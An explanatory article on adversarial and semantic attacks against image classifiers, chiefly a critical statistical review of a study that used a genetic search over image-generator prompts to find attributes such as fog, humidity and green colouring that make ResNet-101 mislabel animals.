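# Fog, humidity and other everyday attributes that make image classifiers fail

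## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and everyday attributes

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. Photo libraries use classifiers to sort pictures, and driver-assistance systems use them to tell a pedestrian from a post. The best classifiers correctly name about nine in ten clean test photographs, even with a thousand names to choose from, but they also make mistakes a person would not. Much of the research on these mistakes concerns noise too faint to see. Other research looks at visible attributes, such as fog, a strange colour or a dog in a jumper. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an automated search for written descriptions that lead an image generator to produce pictures a classifier gets wrong. Words like "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" appeared repeatedly in the successful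 descriptions.

Semantic attributes are features of a scene, such as fog, colour or pose, that a person can name and that do not change what the object is, so a horse in fog is still a horse.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and an ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many classifiers first shrink the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 150,528 numbers.

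The simplest classifier has 150,528 weights for every name on its list, one for each number in the image. To score a name, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. It then picks the name with the highest score. A modern neural network repeats this multiplying and adding in many layers, with a simple non-linear step between one layer and the next, and the last layer produces the scores. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many labelled photographs, so that the right name scores higher. The usual collection for training is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with ten categories (airplane, bird, frog, truck and so on) and pictures only 32 pixels wide.

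This procedure does not tie the score to the features a person would use. Any pattern that went along with the label "horse" in the training photographs can raise the horse score, including the mane and quite possibly the paddock.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on pixel changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or made so that a model gets it wrong although a person would get it right. The classic kind dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely perceptible changes to photographs that caused a network to mislabel them. They computed each change by maximising the network's error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different photographs.

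Researchers needed a rule for "too small to see". The common one caps the change to every number in the picture. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left-hand side, the max norm, is the largest change to any single number. No number may move by more than ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a tiny change can mislead a classifier because its effects add up across many pixel numbers. In the simplest classifier, with pixel numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an image file can record is 1/255. An attacker raises every number with a positive weight by that amount and lowers every number with a negative weight. All these changes move the score in the same direction, by a total of 150,528 × 1/255, or about 590 times the size of an average weight. Shifting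 the score as far by changing numbers from darkest to brightest would require changing about 590 of them. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel.

In a real network, an attacker cannot work out how to change a picture from the weights of a single layer, but can use the gradient, which gives the direction to change each number in the picture to increase the network's error J. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this with the formula x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J). In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, the network classifies an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. The value of ε in that example was 0.007, which matches the smallest step in the image file's pixel values after the network rescales them.

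The main defence is adversarial training, which alters the training images in this same way and teaches the model the right label anyway. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on attacked images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The standard bounds on these alterations are now 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), among other recent work, uses the ImageNet bound. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labels 75.28 percent of images correctly under attack and 93.6 percent without one, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model without an attack. The 30 ImageNet models in the survey average 46.69 percent under attack. After a decade of work, models are still vulnerable to these attacks, but they have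 improved, and researchers can all measure the improvement in the same way.

The bound also means that nobody has to check what the altered picture shows, because a picture of a panda still shows a panda if no pixel value has changed by more than 4/255.

### Colour shifts and the end of the limit

Outside a laboratory, viewers don't have the original photograph to compare with the altered one, so an attacker gains nothing by staying within 4/255. *Light as Deception* (2025) describes how this objection led researchers away from the small-change rule and toward changes of colour, lighting and content. Weather can also change an image by more than the limit allows.

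Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrote the new rule down. Let F be the classifier and Ω a human viewer. The task is to find a picture x* with

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

so that the person gives the same answer as before and the classifier gives a different one. The pixels may change by any amount.

They described each pixel by hue (its place on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). They left value unchanged and shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another. If the classifier still got the picture right, they tried two new random shifts, up to 1,000 times per picture. They allowed larger saturation shifts as the tries went on, so that milder recolourings came first. The method used no gradients. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard network of the time, fell from 93.6 percent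 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to 5.7 percent on the recoloured ones.

Adversarial training against tiny pixel noise gave a model almost no protection against large colour changes, which cut its accuracy from 87.3 to 8.4 percent. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on recoloured pictures as well, it got 69.1 percent of them right, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.6 to 89.9 percent. They doubted that this training would help against other kinds of semantic change.

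Hosseini and Poovendran say that people still see the same object in a recoloured picture. They had a reason to expect this, since people tend to name things by shape before colour, but the judgement was their own and they tested no viewers. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) later showed 74 people recoloured ImageNet photographs made by the same method and asked them to rate each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The recoloured pictures averaged −1.063 and the untouched ones 0.921. People do notice the recolouring, then, which counts against the claim that the pictures look natural. It barely affects the claim that people still see the same object, since someone can tell that a picture of a purple frog has been altered and still call it a frog. The raters did not have to name the objects, so that claim remains plausible but unmeasured.

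Recolouring also had a much smaller effect in the test by Fazlija and colleagues, where it fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model on 14.2 percent of photographs. In the 2018 test, recolouring made an adversarially trained model misclassify about nine in ten of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. The two tests differ in image size, number of categories and choice of pictures (Fazlija and colleagues used only photographs that showed a single listed object and that the model already labelled correctly), so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The 5.7 percent figure comes from one network tested on very small pictures.

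### Attacks, hard photographs and average losses

The result also depends on the search. A picture counted as a failure if the network got any one of up to 1,000 recoloured versions wrong. With a single random hue shift, the network failed on just over 14 percent of pictures.

Those two ways of counting can give very different results for the same classifier, even when both are done correctly. Suppose a classifier errs on 1 percent of the possible recolourings of every picture. Recolouring each picture once at random will lower accuracy by one point. An attacker who gets 1,000 independent tries per picture will succeed on 99.996 percent of pictures.

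High failure rates from optimised changes therefore show that bad cases exist and that a targeted search can find them. FogFool, the method in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), uses fog for such a search. It lays computed fog over aerial and satellite images and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the pattern until the label changes. The result resembles real fog, but wind and temperature shape real fog independently of any classifier's gradient, so FogFool's success rate doesn't estimate how often real fog causes errors.

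A naturally hard image is an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong, such as a photograph of a stretching cat that it labels as another animal. Researchers disagree about what to call these images. Hosseini and Poovendran count them as adversarial examples with zero perturbation. The definition that Fazlija and colleagues propose excludes them, because it starts from an original that the model labelled correctly. On the broader definition above, the photograph becomes an adversarial example once somebody selects it because it fails. Because of this selection, a collection of a hundred misclassified cats shows that the failure happens in real photographs, but not how often.

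Measuring how often a classifier fails requires an average over images that nobody picked for causing failures. Researchers usually measure this under a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given. For example, *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) added computed fog at eight densities to 1,000 everyday photographs, without searching for patterns that cause errors, and recorded the share of questions that models answered correctly at each density. Camera owners can use results like these, unlike those of an attack, to estimate roughly what to expect in fog.

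The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that the classifier labels wrongly. Zhu and colleagues report it both for pictures from their optimised descriptions and for photographs they found through Google. The formula is the same in both cases, but the meaning of the result depends on how the images got into the test, and using one term for both obscures that difference.

### Two meanings of "high-frequency"

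The abstract of the 2024 study attributes classifier errors to "high-frequency semantic information". Zhu and colleagues use "high-frequency" to mean that a word recurs, though a reader who knows image processing will almost certainly misunderstand the term. They counted the words in the descriptions behind 198 misclassified pictures, from the most successful prompts. Among the weather words, "foggy" made up 46.3 percent and "humid" 35.5 percent.

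In image analysis, frequency means spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies from one pixel to the next. Fur, whiskers and the sharp outline of an ear have high spatial frequency, while a clear sky or the smooth shading along an animal's flank has low spatial frequency. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* uses the term this way when it contrasts its smooth fog with the high-frequency artefacts of ordinary pixel attacks.

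"Foggy" is a high-frequency word, meaning that it is common, and fog removes high-frequency detail, meaning fine detail, from images. These two senses of "high-frequency" are unrelated, so how often the word appears is not evidence that classifiers fail because fine detail is missing. That may be why they fail, but finding out requires measurements on the images.

### What fog does to a picture

Fog consists of small water droplets hanging in the air, and the droplets scatter light. This harms a photograph twice over. Some of the light from the horse never reaches the camera, and some daylight that has nothing to do with the horse bounces off the droplets and into the lens. The standard equation has one term for each:

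I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βz)

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through, and z is the distance to the object in metres. The attenuation coefficient β represents the density of the fog and is measured in units of inverse metres.

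If A is 0.8 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), the value Fauzan and Surya use, and t is 0.46, a piebald horse's dark patches go from a brightness of 0.1 to 0.478, and its light patches from 0.7 to 0.754. Both move toward the grey of the fog, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.276, because fog multiplies contrast at a given distance by the transmission, t.

Since β means little to most people, meteorologists speak of visibility. The WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, defines it by day as the greatest distance at which one can see and recognise a black object against the horizon sky. The equation turns this into a formula. A black object has J = 0, so it appears with brightness A(1 − t) against a sky of brightness A, and its contrast with the sky, as a fraction of A, is exactly t. If the eye gives up when contrast falls to 2 percent, the visibility range V satisfies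 exp(−βV) = 0.02, and hence

V = 3.912/β

Substituting this into the expression for t gives t = exp(−3.912 z/V), so t depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. The table lists the share of an object's light that gets through, calculated from this formula.

| Visibility range | Object at 5 m | Object at 20 m | Object at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| 100 m | 82% | 46% | 14% |
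| 25 m | 46% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Fog is defined as visibility below one kilometre. As the top row shows, fog that barely meets this definition obscures very little of an animal close to the camera. A photo taken on "a foggy day" can look anything from almost clear to blank grey, so readers can't tell how much fog was in a test image without knowing both the visibility and the subject's distance from the camera.

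The constant in the formula also varies between studies. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), a source for much later work on computed fog, uses a threshold of 5 percent instead of 2, which gives V = 2.996/β. According to IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, an entry in a dictionary for lighthouse and buoy authorities, 5 percent is the agreed value for practical observation and 2 percent is for ideal laboratory conditions. Weather stations also use 5 percent. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, their sensors report the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5 percent of its strength. The same fog has a visibility range about 31 percent longer under the 2 percent rule, so figures in metres from studies with different thresholds need converting before they are compared.

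The equation simplifies fog by treating it as equally dense everywhere and its light as the same across the whole picture. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* notes that the second assumption generally holds only by day. The equation also leaves out headlamp glow and the horse's wet coat. Within those limits, it gives "foggy" a definite meaning that a computer can apply to any photograph with known distances.

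### What "humid" looks like

Unlike fog, humidity has no equation for how it changes an image. Humidity is water vapour, a transparent gas, so very humid air can be perfectly clear. A camera picks up water in the air once it has condensed into droplets. *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (2016), like the rest of the fog literature, attributes the scattering to these droplets. Humidity can also show indirectly, as haze over distant hills, mist above a pond, condensation on a window or the lens, damp fur, or shining leaves.

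Zhu and colleagues list "humid" and "foggy" as separate weather words but define neither. An image generator's picture of "a humid day" depends on the photographs that people had captioned with "humid". It might show thin fog, in which case the two words partly mean the same thing. It might equally show a cat in front of a green, dripping forest, where the air is clear and the unusual part is the background.

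## Searching for prompts that fool a classifier

Zhu and colleagues searched through words. Gradient methods work on pixels because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but they are little help with words because there is nothing halfway between "foggy" and "sunny". The researchers also wanted to use Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Outsiders cannot see Midjourney's parameters or compute its gradients. A genetic algorithm avoids both problems because it needs only a score for each candidate. It starts with a small population of random candidates, scores them, combines the better ones into new candidates, and repeats.

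### A sentence with seven slots

All the animal prompts follow one sentence pattern, with slots for the number of animals, their colour, their appearance, a gesture, a background, the weather and the viewing angle. A completed prompt might describe two green cats wearing glasses, stretching on the grass on a foggy day and viewed from the side. The animal's name stays fixed throughout a search. Every prompt also includes the instruction that the animal faces forward and occupies the main part of the scene.

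The weather slot takes one of eight words: sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid. The main paper prints only this list in full, and the others are in a supplement. If every slot had eight words, the pattern would allow about two million prompts per animal. Zhu and colleagues quote a price of 12 US cents per picture for DALL·E 3, another commercial generator. At that price, making eight pictures for every prompt would cost about two million dollars per animal. Their search used 20 prompts at a time for eight generations, which comes to roughly 1,280 pictures, or about 150 dollars.

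### How a prompt gets its score

For each prompt, Midjourney produced eight pictures and a classifier labelled them. The classifier was ResNet-101, a widely used network with 101 layers. The prompt p then received a score, its fitness:

F(p) = ASR(p) + λ · SEM(p)

ASR(p) is the attack success rate over those eight pictures, where the right answer is the animal named in the prompt. Nobody checks that the pictures show the animal. If the prompt asks for a cat and Midjourney draws an empty misty meadow, any answer other than "cat" still counts as a failure. A generated image that no longer shows the object its label names is called an out-of-class image.

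The SEM term is there to discourage this. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP converts the picture into one list of numbers, E_I, and a text such as "a photo of a cat" into another, E_T. SEM is the cosine of the angle between them:

SEM = (E_I · E_T) / (‖E_I‖ ‖E_T‖)

The number λ sets how much this match counts, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.1.

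Suppose ResNet-101 mislabels six of the eight pictures from a cat prompt, and their average similarity to "a photo of a cat" is 0.26. The prompt's fitness is 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.776. Another prompt gives pictures with hardly any cat in them, so their average similarity is only 0.16, but the classifier mislabels seven of the eight. Its fitness is 0.875 + 0.016 = 0.891, well above the first prompt's, because the extra mislabelled picture adds 0.125 and the lower similarity subtracts only 0.010.

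No realistic similarity score would have reversed that. A cosine can lie between −1 and 1, but CLIP's scores for pictures and captions fill a much narrower range. Hessel and colleagues found no negative scores in the four collections they examined for *CLIPScore* (2021), and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the working range as 0 to 0.4. With λ at 0.1, SEM can therefore add at most about 0.04, a third of what one more misclassified picture adds. λ would have to exceed 1.25 for a difference of 0.1 in similarity to outweigh one misclassified picture.

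The imbalance is worse for a single picture. If SEM is an average over the eight pictures, as it seems to be, a picture whose similarity drops from 0.4 to 0 lowers its prompt's score by 0.005. If the classifier had labelled that picture correctly and now doesn't, the score rises by 25 times as much. SEM can break ties between equally misleading prompts, but it can't stop the search from favouring pictures without the animal.

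### What ten volunteers saw

Zhu and colleagues tested the SEM term by running the search with and without it, stopping each time once the ASR passed 70 percent. They then asked ten volunteers, aged 19 to 28, to rate 50 misclassified pictures from each version from 1 to 10 for how much of the target animal they contained. The pictures made with SEM averaged 8.1, compared with 3.3 for those made without it.

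When the search rewarded only misclassification, it settled on pictures in which people saw little of the animal, as the 3.3 shows. A classifier that doesn't label such a picture "horse" may be right.

The 8.1 is good news for the method, but it's hard to explain by how the search selects prompts. The search picks prompts in proportion to their fitness, so if two prompts each mislead the classifier on six pictures, the one with a similarity of 0.26 is only 1.3 percent more likely to be picked than the one with 0.16. This assumes λ was still 0.1, which it presumably was, since Zhu and colleagues say they kept the other settings the same. Even if such small advantages built up over the generations, they seem too weak to explain the gap. Fifty pictures can also come from as few as seven prompts, so one or two unlucky searches may have made the version without SEM look worse than it usually is.

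An average of 8.1 is also possible with some failures in the set. If forty pictures were rated 10 and ten were rated 1, the average would be 8.2, even though a fifth of the pictures had no recognisable animal. The volunteers rated pictures made for this comparison, so their scores apply only indirectly to the main results.

### Breeding the next generation

Each search starts with 20 prompts whose slots hold random words. To make a new prompt, the program draws two existing ones as parents, and the chance of drawing prompt i is its share of the total fitness:

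P(i) = F(p_i) / Σ_j F(p_j)

If the 20 prompts have an average fitness of 0.4, their total is 8, and the prompt with a fitness of 0.891 has an 11 percent chance of being chosen in each draw. An average prompt has a 5 percent chance. A prompt that never fooled the classifier has about a 0.3 percent chance, because its fitness consists only of its SEM bonus.

In a step called crossover, the new prompt takes each of its seven words at random from one parent or the other. A child of "two green cats on a foggy day" and "one red cat on a sunny day" might be "two red cats on a foggy day".

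Next, the program gives every word a 1 percent chance of mutating into another word from the same list. Twenty prompts of seven words each contain 140 words, so one or two change per generation, and the search mostly reshuffles the words drawn at random at the start. The program then scores the new prompts and selects the survivors in another lottery weighted by fitness.

In every generation, the program also finds the prompt with the lowest fitness, picks two of its words at random and deletes them from the word lists. Zhu and colleagues report that this cut the number of queries needed to pass an ASR of 70 percent from 201 to 127. This saving is useful when the image generator charges for each picture, but the deletions make the surviving words harder to interpret.

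### How often the classifier failed

Zhu and colleagues ran the search for ten animals: cat, dog, spider, horse, chicken, butterfly, cow, sheep, elephant and squirrel. They attacked two versions of ResNet-101. One was trained on ImageNet, which has 118 categories for dogs but only one for horses. They fine-tuned the other on Animals-10, a collection of about 28,000 pictures of these ten animals. All the classifiers they fine-tuned on Animals-10 exceeded 98 percent accuracy on it.

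They compared the search with three simpler ways of writing prompts. Plain prompts just name the animal. Random prompts use random words. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, picks prompts so that every small combination of words appears. The table lists the average ASR over the ten animals.

| Prompts | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-101 fine-tuned on Animals-10 |
|---|---|---|
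| Plain | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

(The printed figures contain small slips. The ten values behind the 29.3 average 30.5, and some of the plain-prompt rates fit 120 pictures per animal better than the stated 160. Neither affects the comparison.)

Random words alone raised the failure rate from 4.1 to 36.5 percent, so many of the failures come simply from asking for an odd picture. Some of these pictures may have confused the classifier. In others, Midjourney may have failed to draw the animal because the prompt made seven requests at once. The average failure rates don't distinguish between these two causes.

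The search raised the failure rate by another 48 percentage points. Its effect was clearest for chickens, where random words fooled the ImageNet-trained network on 3.0 percent of pictures and the searched prompts fooled it on 77.2 percent. The rate had much less room to rise for dogs, because the same network already failed on 29.2 percent of plain dog pictures and 76.5 percent of those made with random words. The search raised that to 89.4 percent.

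The fine-tuned network had nearly the opposite pattern with random words, failing on 12.7 percent of dogs and 46.8 percent of chickens. This difference suggests that a word like "foggy" is not equally harmful to every classifier, and that the failures depend heavily on how each network learned its categories.

Scoring each prompt on only eight pictures also risks selecting prompts that got lucky. A prompt whose pictures fool the classifier 70 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of scoring seven or eight out of eight. A search that keeps the top scorers will collect some of these prompts, and their scores should fall when Midjourney generates new pictures. Zhu and colleagues repeated the generation and found the attack stable (details are in the supplement), so luck probably doesn't account for much of the 84.7 percent. But that figure is for prompts chosen to fool the classifier,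 and pictures from an ordinary request for a horse will fool it at a rate much closer to the plain-prompt rate.

### The words that survived

Zhu and colleagues based their word count on the 198 pictures from prompts that fooled the classifier around seven or eight times out of eight. The table lists the most common words.

| Slot | Word | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | green | 61.0% |
| Gesture | stretching | 53.3% |
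| Number | two | 50.5% |
| Weather | foggy | 46.3% |
| Appearance | wearing clothes | 38.1% |
| Weather | humid | 35.5% |
| Appearance | wearing a pair of glasses | 35.5% |

Without selection, each of the eight weather words would appear in 12.5 percent of prompts. "Foggy" appeared 3.7 times as often and "humid" 2.8 times as often, and together they filled 82 percent of the weather slots. The same comparison isn't possible for "green" or "stretching" without knowing how many words were on their lists. If there were only two gestures, for example, 53.3 percent would be close to the 50 percent expected without selection.

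Zhu and colleagues describe their aim as finding the natural conditions that mislead classifiers, but the most common word on their list was "green", which their abstract leaves out. The list also includes clothes and glasses. Real horses stand in fog, but green horses and horses wearing glasses are a problem mainly for people who use image generators, and a classifier that fails on all of them could still work well on a farm.

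### Does "foggy" cause the failures?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these counts that pictures with the common attributes tend to cause errors. They may be right, but the counts are weaker evidence than they appear.

The tallies count weather words in prompts, and a word is counted even if the resulting picture shows no fog or mist. Nobody reports how many of the 198 pictures actually contained fog. SEM compares each picture with "a photo of a cat" or its equivalent, so a picture scores well for containing the cat, whatever the weather.

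The effective sample is also smaller than 198, because each prompt produced eight pictures and so could be counted up to eight times. If every prompt contributed seven or eight failures, the 198 failures came from 25 to 28 prompts. "Foggy" would then have appeared in about 12 or 13 of them, compared with three expected by chance.

It isn't clear how Zhu and colleagues arrived at these prompts or at the percentages. The horse search against the ImageNet-trained network reached 95.6 percent, or 153 of 160 pictures, which requires at least 17 of its 20 final prompts to have scored seven or eight. The butterfly search must have had at least 15 more. That makes at least 32 prompts, but the 198 pictures could have come from at most 28. Either the 198 pictures are a sample from a larger set, or many of the final prompts were copies of one another. Zhu and colleagues don't say which in the main paper,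 and they don't give the denominator of the percentages. It can hardly be the 198 pictures, since 46.3 percent of 198 is 91.7, and no whole number out of 25, 26, 27 or 28 prompts gives 46.3 percent either.

Even so, if the 26 prompts had been drawn independently, the chance of getting at least 12 foggy ones would be roughly one in 40,000. But prompts in one population share ancestors, so they resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with fog.

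Imagine that no weather word has any effect on the classifier. Two starting prompts have the same weather word one time in eight. In each generation, two prompts also have a one in 20 chance of copying their weather word from the same ancestor. After eight generations, the chance that two prompts in the same population share a weather word is

1 − (7/8) × (19/20)⁸ ≈ 0.42

so it has more than tripled through copying alone. Biologists call this drift, and it is strong in small populations. Some word will usually come to dominate the weather slot by the end, whether or not it does anything. This calculation leaves out mutation, which would lower the figure slightly, and the extra lottery for survival, which would raise it.

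Selection can also spread a harmless word along with a harmful one. Suppose "green" confuses the classifier, "foggy" doesn't, and the best prompt in the starting population happens to contain both. That prompt gets more offspring, and many of them inherit "foggy". Crossover gradually separates the two words, since a child takes both from that parent only a quarter of the time. But eight generations from 20 ancestors aren't enough to separate them reliably, particularly when the best prompts are repeatedly crossed with their relatives.

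The deletion step adds more noise because it removes two random words from the worst prompt, whether or not they made the prompt fail. "Snowy" could disappear from the list because it shared a prompt with a plain brown cat sitting on a lawn. Two of the seven slots lose a word in each generation, so a full search would remove about two of the eight weather words. Each of the remaining six would then have a 17 percent share by chance, up from 12.5 percent. So a word's absence from the final prompts is poor evidence that classifiers handle it correctly.

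Zhu and colleagues ran a separate search for each animal, so luck in the cat search has no influence on the horse search. If drift alone explained the results, "foggy" might win for cats, "windy" for horses and "sunny" for spiders, and no word would stand out in the total. This is a good argument against drift if the analysed prompts come evenly from all ten animals. If most of them come from horses and butterflies, two lucky starting populations could produce the same totals. The published percentages combine the animals, so they don't show how evenly the prompts are spread.

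It is also slight evidence of a real effect that the two leading words were "foggy" and "humid". Generators may well draw both as mist, and two words picked at random from the eight would be this pair one time in 28. I would give this limited weight, though, because "rainy" and "stormy" would have been just as easy to explain afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues wrote 20 random control prompts for each of the ten animals, 200 in all, and about 25 of them should contain "foggy". Because the prompts were random, "foggy" appeared alongside a random mix of colours, poses and backgrounds. Comparing the failure rate of those 25 with that of the other 175 would reveal any large effect of the word, but the paper reports only the averages for each animal.

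### The follow-up with 48 pictures

Zhu and colleagues tested the common words on new pictures. They wrote 12 prompts that combined several of the words, such as "an image of dog wearing clothes on a foggy day", and had Midjourney make 48 pictures. ResNet-101 misclassified 35 of them (72.9 percent), which the researchers compare with the 29.3 percent for random words.

This is better evidence than the word counts. The pictures are new, so a lucky score in the search can't explain the result, and drift can't make a harmless set of words harmful. The difference of more than 40 points is far too large to be explained by the small sample. With 48 independent pictures, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, and it is somewhat larger here because several pictures share each prompt. Some of the common words, in combination, lead to more failures than random words.

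The two sets of pictures aren't fully comparable. The template for the random prompts specifies an animal that faces forward and fills most of the scene, but the example prompt from the follow-up doesn't. The follow-up's dogs may have been smaller or turned away, which would make them harder to recognise in any weather. Its short prompt has fewer strange details than the seven-slot template, though, which ought to make its pictures easier to recognise. The paper also doesn't mention any check that the 48 pictures still showed the right animal.

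The larger difficulty is that the words came in combinations. If clothes alone confused the classifier on 73 percent of pictures and fog had no effect, "a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day" would still have a 73 percent failure rate. Separating the two effects requires pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a dog in clothes on a foggy day and a dog in clothes on a sunny day, with enough pictures of each to compare failure rates. None of the tests on generated pictures varied "foggy" alone, so they support the claim that this group of words is harmful but don't show how much of the harm comes from fog.

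### Changing the numbers behind a word

*SD-NAE* describes a different way to make a generator produce misleading pictures. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose parameters are public, so gradients are available. Stable Diffusion first converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers called a token embedding. SD-NAE starts with a prompt such as "A high-quality image of cat" and changes only the embedding of "cat", keeping the wording and the random noise from which the picture develops fixed. It adjusts the embedding in 20 small steps, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

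The researchers took 100 random ImageNet categories and dropped those in which the classifier, a ResNet-50, got less than 90 percent of generated pictures right. From the remaining 25, they chose ten that people could identify without doubt, including broccoli, forklifts and lions. For each category they prepared 20 starting pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. A run succeeded if any picture along the way fooled the classifier while the researchers themselves still saw the right object in it. Of the 200 runs, 43.5 percent succeeded.

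This is about half the rate that Zhu and colleagues report, but the two figures measure different things. SD-NAE began with pictures that the classifier got right, and a failure counted only if a person confirmed that the object was present, so a picture of an empty meadow would not have counted. These conditions lower its rate, but SD-NAE also had up to 20 chances per run, which raises it.

Adjusting the class word worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Changing the starting noise succeeded in 10 percent of runs, and changing the encoded version of the whole sentence succeeded in 20 percent. According to the researchers, changes to the whole sentence are partly wasted on tokens that have little to do with the object. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) also optimises the embedding of the class word.

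The resulting pictures differ from the originals in colour, background, viewing angle, style and pose, often in several of these at once. The adjusted numbers don't correspond to English words, so a person has to look at the misclassified lion and guess whether the light, the angle or the missing savannah caused the error. A prompt search gives candidate explanations in words, and a later experiment can change them one at a time.

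## Photographs and cameras in use

Zhu and colleagues also tested their words on photographs. They searched Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day" and gave 50 of the resulting pictures to ResNet-101, which mislabelled 42.0 percent of them. It mislabelled 14.0 percent of another 50 pictures that they found by searching with random words.

This test matters more to camera owners than the prompt search does, because it used real photographs. Luck in the search can't explain the result, and the same is true of the follow-up with 48 generated pictures.

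### A difference of 28 points

The two percentages stand for 21 errors and 7 errors. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 50 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 50) ≈ 0.085

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 28 points, from about 11 to 45. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could be modest or very large.

That calculation treats the 50 pictures in each group as independent, and they probably aren't. Photographs that match the same search phrase resemble each other, and search results often include several shots from one photographer. Suppose each group came from five phrases with ten pictures each (the main paper doesn't give the number). If outcomes for pictures from the same phrase had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval would widen to between 5 and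 51 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would include zero.

### Fog, stretching and the choice of pictures

Like the result for the 48 generated pictures, the 42.0 percent combines several attributes. For example, if half of the photographs showed fog and the other half showed stretching animals, a failure rate of about 70 percent for the stretching animals would produce the 42.0 percent even if fog made no difference.

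A fairly small experiment could separate the two. With about 40 photographs of horses in fog and 40 of horses in clear air, a rise from 14 to 42 percent would be statistically significant about four times in five. Detecting a rise from 14 to 24 percent as reliably would require about 240 of each.

The kind of animal also affects the failure rate. In the earlier experiment with random words, the ImageNet-trained network failed on 76.5 percent of generated dogs and 3.0 percent of generated chickens. At those rates, replacing 19 chickens with 19 dogs in a group of 50 would raise the group's failure rate by 28 points, even if the weather had no effect. Failure rates for photographs are presumably lower, so the same increase would take more dogs. Still, the comparison is only fair if both groups contain the same animals in the same numbers, and the main paper doesn't say whether they did.

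Google also affects which pictures are chosen, because it matches a phrase largely to the words around an image. Few photographers would mention thin fog that barely dulls a horse five metres away. The pictures that rank well for "a horse in a foggy day" are more likely to be striking, such as a small dark silhouette against a pale sunrise. A classifier may fail on that photograph because the horse is tiny or backlit. Searches for stretching cats have a similar problem, since the most popular pictures probably show the most contorted cats.

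Even the control photographs seem to have been harder to classify than usual. Animals-10 consists of pictures from Google Images, and every network that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on it got more than 98 percent of them right. They name the network they used for the photographs only as ResNet-101. If it was the fine-tuned version, its 14.0 percent error rate on the control group was at least seven times its usual rate. If it was the ImageNet-trained version, some of the errors may come from its trouble with dogs.

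ResNet-101 failed less often on photographs than on generated pictures, with 42.0 percent against 72.9 for the common words and 14.0 against 29.3 for random words. We would expect this if some generated pictures failed to show the animal properly. But the prompts also asked for stranger pictures than most photographers can take, so the generator's mistakes may not explain the whole drop. The common words raised the failure rate by a similar factor in both cases, 2.5 for generated pictures and 3 for photographs, which modestly supports the claim that this group of attributes causes trouble outside Midjourney.

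In a different test with a real camera, Zhu and colleagues printed their generated pictures, photographed the prints and reported that ResNet-101 still got them wrong. The misleading features therefore remain after printing and photographing. However, the fog in those photographs was printed, so the test offers little evidence about the effect of real fog or humidity.

### ImageNet-A, a collection of failures

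Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) had already gathered difficult photographs on a much larger scale for *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded those that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and picked clear examples from the rest by hand. The collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 of ImageNet's categories. DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the selection, labelled only about 2 percent of them correctly, although much newer models get most of them right.

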